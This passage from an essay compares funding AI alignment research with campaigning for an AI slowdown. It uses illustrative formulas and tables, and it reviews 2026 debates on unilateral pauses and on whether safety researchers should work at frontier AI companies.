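Grace's calculation assumes that the delay lowers the risk, and her critics should concentrate on that assumption. A rule that slowed only the careful companies could lead to six million deaths and make extinction more likely. An early failure could also discredit better proposals. Her argument justifies a strict limit when officials are unsure how strict to be, but advocates who accept it still have to check which companies a bill would slow.

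## Divide the next unit of money or work between the two

A donor who could give the same sum to an alignment laboratory or to a campaign for a slowdown can conveniently compare the two in months of research. A slowdown gives researchers more months to work, and extra researchers get more done in each month.

### How much delay a research grant is worth

Let E be all the useful alignment work that researchers finish before AI becomes dangerous:

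**E = R^λ × T**

R is the rate of research and T is the number of months left. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, measures diminishing returns. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and compete for the same compute. T has no exponent, on the assumption that a team gets as much done in its second year as in its first.

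Alignment succeeds if E exceeds the difficulty of the problem, D. Nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten. A reasonable starting guess is that it is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10 units of work, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. That amounts to an even spread on a logarithmic scale. The value of extra effort follows in three steps:

1. Taking logarithms gives ln E = λ ln R + ln T.
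2. A small percentage change in a quantity changes its logarithm by about the same percentage. So 10% more time adds about 10% to ln E (0.1), while 10% more research adds only λ times as much.
3. Because of the even spread, the chance of success rises in proportion to ln E.

The gain in the chance of success, P, is therefore

**ΔP ≈ (ΔT/T + λΔR/R) ÷ ln(D_max/D_min)**

where D_max and D_min are the highest and lowest difficulties considered possible.

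As an invented example, suppose AI becomes dangerous in 24 months, λ is 0.5, and a group of donors can pay for 10% more research throughout. The extra research raises E by about 5%, as would a delay of 1.2 months (5% of 24). Advocacy that costs the same is the better investment only if it gains more than 1.2 months on average, counting the campaigns that fail. A campaign with a 5% chance of winning a one-year delay gains 0.6 months on average, so research is better. With a 20% chance, the campaign gains 2.4 months on average, so advocacy is better.

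This multiplication slightly overstates the value of long delays, because the twelfth extra month adds a smaller percentage than the first. In an exact calculation, a one-year delay needs about a 12% chance of success, rather than 10%, to match the research.

With a thousandfold range of difficulty, either 10% more research or 1.2 months of delay adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success (5% divided by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000). The gain would be about one point with a hundredfold range and about a third of a point with a millionfold range. The range affects both options equally, so two people can disagree widely about how hard alignment is and still agree on which option is better. This does not apply to someone who is sure that alignment needs far more work than researchers could finish in a few years. For that person, small gains from either option are worthless,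 and only a very long halt could help.

Few donors can expand the whole field by 10%. If the world spends $500 million a year on alignment research, another invented figure, a $1 million grant adds 0.1% over two years, which is worth about nine hours of delay. A campaign that cost the same would do better if it had more than about a one-in-450 chance of delaying dangerous AI by six months. The calculation is the same for one person joining a field of 1,000 researchers. However, nobody can tell in advance whether a campaign's chance is one in 450 or one in 5,000, and the campaign faces opponents with far more money.

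### Changing the guesses

| Months left | λ | Delay worth as much as 10% more research |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.5 | 1.2 months |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.6 months |
| 60 | 0.5 | 3 months |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.5 months |
| 24 | 0.8 | 1.9 months |

People who expect dangerous AI soon should therefore value each month of delay more. They also have less time to bring about a delay, since a law that takes 18 months to pass comes too late if the danger arrives in 12.

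The right value of λ depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Three ten-month experiments take 30 months if each depends on the result of the one before, whether the field has 50 people or 5,000. If most of the remaining work is like this, λ is close to zero and extra money for researchers buys little. If it consists of many separate tests that different teams can run at once, λ is higher.

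The formula also assumes a constant rate of research, which is doubtful now that AI agents can do some of the work. Suppose research capacity doubles every six months. With λ at 0.5, monthly progress then doubles every year, and an extra month at the end of the two years adds 7.7% to the total instead of 4.2%. The delay needed to match 10% more research falls from 1.2 months to about 20 days. This favours constraints that apply near the dangerous stage, provided they allow alignment research to continue.

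Capability spillover counts against research. In the original example, if the extra research brings dangerous AI forward by more than about 1.1 months, it does more harm than good.

### Adding adoption and power

Successful research achieves nothing if developers ignore it, and it could still leave a small group in control of everyone else. The chance of a good outcome, G, is then

**G = a × P × (1 − c)**

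Here a is the chance that developers adopt the methods, and c is the chance that a small group takes power once AI is obedient. The 23% from nonplus is a possible starting figure for c, though it is largely guesswork. If c is 23%, a is 60% and P is 50%, then G is 23.1%.

The next table compares ways to spend the same sum, assuming each law has a 10% chance of passing. It uses the exact formula rather than the approximation for small changes.

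| Use of the money | What changes if it succeeds | Average gain in G, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more research | P rises to 50.7% | 0.32 |
| The same research, with spillover that costs a month | P rises to 50.1% | 0.03 |
| A law that gains 12 months | P rises to 55.9% | 0.27 |
| A law that makes developers use safeguards | a rises to 70% | 0.39 |
| The same law, written so that it concentrates power | a rises to 70%, c to 28% | 0.21 |
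| The same law, with firm limits on officials and company heads | a rises to 70%, c falls to 18% | 0.56 |

Low adoption reduces the value of delay and research by the same proportion, so it doesn't by itself favour either. It does favour laws that raise adoption, which can be worth more than research even if they gain no time. Research becomes worth more if developers already adopt nearly everything. With adoption (a) at 95%, the law could add at most five points to adoption, worth 0.19 points on average, while the research would be worth 0.50.

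Power concentration can also reverse the ranking. Research ranks above the safeguards law if the law raises c by more than about two points, and the law becomes harmful if it raises c by more than 11 points. Small changes in the law's wording can therefore matter more than the choice between law and research.

The model only partly supports Carlsmith's position that the two approaches are complements. When difficulty could lie almost anywhere, the gains from time and research simply add together. In that case, the reason to fund both is that each has diminishing returns, and a donor should move money between them until the last dollar does equal good in each.

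The two measures do complement each other when the target is better known. Consider again the researchers who need to do 18 months' work but have only 12 months. A three-month delay lets them do 15 months' work, and making them 20% faster lets them do 14.4, so neither is enough alone. Together, the two measures let them do exactly 18. Adoption and research also complement each other. Raising adoption by ten points adds 3.9 points to G when research has a 50% chance of success, and 5.4 when it has a 70% chance.

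### The exchange between Herd and cousin_it

On November 28, 2026, Herd and cousin_it published a debate on LessWrong about how to divide effort between alignment and slowing AI down. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were willing to stop. Each persuaded the other on many points, whereas an earlier debate between them, about the risk of making powerful AI obey one person or a few, had brought them little closer to agreement.

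Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), from a satirical site written by an AI model, summarises the two debaters' final statements. By its account, cousin_it thinks activism for a slowdown is undervalued and wants to move some money towards it, because AI companies work much faster than society can react. cousin_it gives the example of Ralph Nader, who made cars safer without working on car technology.

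Nader's example is a better argument for laws that increase the adoption of existing protections than for delay. Engineers had already invented the modern seat belt when he published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, and his campaign helped make carmakers install such protections. Some AI protections also exist and go unused, as OpenAI's did in July. But nobody has yet invented the equivalent of a seat belt for superintelligence, and activism alone can't produce one.

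According to Barlark, Herd's answer is that the choice depends on the particular project and that broad arguments for either side can't settle it. Herd offers simple mathematical models with a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. Entering one's own estimates is a sensible way to use any such model, including the one above, because the main value of these models is to show which guess a person's conclusion depends on.

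They also consider the fear that alignment work hides warning signs. A researcher who shares it might put off the work until the last minute and let visible failures happen first. In the exchange, they compare this to a game of chicken with the headlights off. The comparison seems right because the plan requires a failure big enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive, which nobody can arrange.

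The debaters agree that people should work urgently on both approaches and on better ways to choose between them. They differ mainly on what to do in the meantime, while everyone, on this account, is mostly guessing. cousin_it would shift some money to activism now. Herd would judge each project separately and give first priority to finding out whether today's alignment results predict anything about systems smarter than people.

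Herd's question affects the value of delay as well as research. If today's methods won't carry over, an extra year of work on them is also wasted. Doubt about them is therefore a reason to fund tests of whether they generalise, and another reason to save the delay for the critical window.

### The dispute over stopping unilaterally

Choosing a job is a harder version of the same problem, because one career is difficult to split. Alexander's October 31 essay started the latest argument about this choice. He sorts the available strategies into two groups, with names adapted from the AI Futures Project.

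Plan A is a global pause, preferably for decades, during which people could work on alignment or on raising human intelligence. Plan C applies if the race continues. The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, then agree to pause for as long as their joint lead lasts. They spend that time on alignment research with the help of nearly superintelligent AI systems, and release the result just before a less careful company catches up. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if no global pause arrives in time.

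He wants people to work as hard as possible for Plan A and keep Plan C ready. He opposes SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), which he defines as the view that companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if others will race on, that their employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and that countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever China does. He objects that SURA gives up much of Plan C's chance of success while improving the chance of Plan A very slightly, if at all.

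To see what the objection depends on, suppose, using invented numbers, that Plan A has a 15% chance of happening and an 80% chance of working if it does. Otherwise the world gets Plan C, which works 30% of the time. The total chance of success is then 37.5%, and about two-thirds of that comes from Plan C.

| Effect of resignations and unilateral stops | Chance of success before | After |
|---|---|---|
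| Plan A's chance of happening rises to 17%; Plan C's chance of working falls from 30% to 29% | 37.5% | 37.7% |
| Plan A's chance of happening rises to 17%; Plan C's chance of working falls from 30% to 28% | 37.5% | 36.8% |
| Plan A's chance of happening rises to 17%; Plan C's chance of working falls from 5% to 4.7% | 16.3% | 17.5% |

In the first two rows, a difference of one percentage point determines whether SURA helps. In the last row, Plan C already had little chance of working, so weakening it does little harm. Much of the disagreement over tactics is therefore about how likely companies are to solve alignment during a race.

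In his reply, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the point about Plan C's share of the total and calls it Alexander's strongest. He agrees that the world as a whole should pursue Plan A while preparing for Plan C, but he doesn't think every person or group has to do both. He tentatively expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, but concedes that extreme forms could hurt it. Reasonable forms might help, for example, by making a company fear loud resignations if it fails to stop when it said it would. Mowshowitz also argues that people should need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

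Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C amounts in practice to ordinary racing, though he claims only medium confidence in the piece. He says the plan's supporters think that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good side, so they conclude that they should build it first. He thinks a nationalist who wants America to dominate the world through AI reasons in much the same way.

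Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, which he admires. In them, Alexander recommended "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for both. Buterin also asks whether the world would be better off if everyone followed a given rule. Plan C fails that test because every company can believe it is the careful one and speed up.

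This is a strong objection to trusting a company's opinion of itself, but it doesn't answer Alexander's practical worry about what happens when others break the rule. In Grace's version of the arms race, a player who holds back while the other builds does worse than one who builds too. Irving's conditional pause, which ends if rivals don't pause too, comes closest to satisfying both men. Every company could follow that rule without leaving the race to its rivals for good.

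Plan C also requires a company to give up its whole lead when that lead is most valuable. Anthropic's six-week delay, which forecasters think postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, is some evidence of willingness to slow down, but giving up a lead of several months would be a much larger sacrifice.

### Whether to work at a frontier developer

In an open letter of October 8, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He wrote partly from experience, having told himself for years that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them. He now regards this as motivated reasoning. He thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim that America must beat China, and each company's claim that only it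 would use superintelligence morally.

Bengio acknowledges that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, and says he isn't judging those who stay. He also invites them to join LawZero and similar groups, which he says lack time and people. An alignment researcher who accepted would change employers while staying in the same field. His letter is therefore a weaker argument for quitting when someone's only alternative is to leave AI safety.

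*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) addresses that person. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants, so refusing a job there won't slow either company. Someone equally able will take it and may care less about extinction. Such a person would be more likely to patch faults in the current model than to study methods that might work on superintelligence. An employee can also influence decisions, and resigning attracts more attention than never joining. Halberstadt advises people to announce in advance what would make them leave, so that their friends can hold them to it.

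One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same argument. If an equally good replacement is waiting, a worried researcher can leave without harming the alignment team and do something that only a worried person would do. The commenter thought that METR and the advocacy group Encode probably reduce extinction risk more per person than most company alignment teams, and also struggle to find staff. The commenter also doubted the premise, having seen company jobs go unfilled or go to weaker candidates. Halberstadt accepted that people with a better job in AI safety should keep it, but said that Halberstadt's own realistic alternative was ordinary programming.

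A small calculation shows why both can be right. Suppose a worried researcher would spend 60% of a company job on work that might apply to superintelligence, and the person hired otherwise would spend 20%. Taking the job then adds 0.4 years of such work per year. Joining an independent evaluator whose post would otherwise stay empty adds a full year of the evaluator's work. The evaluator is therefore the better choice if a year of its work is more than 40% as valuable as a year of the company work on superintelligence, while the company job is better than ordinary programming. The calculation leaves out any help the researcher gives the company in selling its models or speeding up its research.

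In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explains that he left for METR, an evaluator, because competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. His move keeps his technical skill in the field and adds to independent checking, which is short of people.

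According to Barlark, Herd's statement suggests that under 5% of the companies' alignment workers should ideally quit loudly, along with a larger share of those who make AI more capable. If everyone who worries about the danger leaves, only optimists will be left in the companies to assess it. The 5% figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound. Early resignations bring most of the publicity, and later ones add less while still removing people who might raise an alarm inside.

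Some evidence suggests that resignations work, but it is thin. On September 9, *Time* published an interview with Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic with a public warning, and three days later Amodei called on the industry to pace the frontier. But the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier, and more than a thousand employees had already signed a statement in July. Coxon may have influenced the timing of Amodei's call more than the decision to make it.

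### A procedure for each decision

A donor can compare a research project with a campaign as follows:

1. Estimate how many months remain, how much the grant would enlarge the field, and how strong diminishing returns are. Multiply the three to find the delay that would be worth as much.
2. Reduce that figure if a company would have funded the work anyway, and subtract any time lost to capability spillover.
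3. Estimate the campaign's chance of success and how many months its law would gain. Using the formula for G, include any change in adoption or in the concentration of power.
4. Repeat the calculation with pessimistic and optimistic guesses. If the same option wins each time, fund it. If the winner keeps changing, split the money, or give it to whichever team has the better record.

A legislator rarely has to choose, because one law can require safeguards, charge for compute and spend the proceeds on alignment research. If opponents will allow only one provision, it should require safeguards if developers aren't using good ones that already exist, or gain time to develop them if the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. Either provision needs limits on the officials who would use it.

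A researcher should compare two actual jobs instead of two causes, starting with who would otherwise fill each job and what that person would work on. A job at a frontier developer is worth taking if it offers real freedom to study methods that might work on more capable systems, and if no independent group needs the same skills more. Before starting, the researcher should list what the company would have to do to make staying wrong, and give the list to someone outside the company. If the company does something on the list, the researcher should leave publicly.
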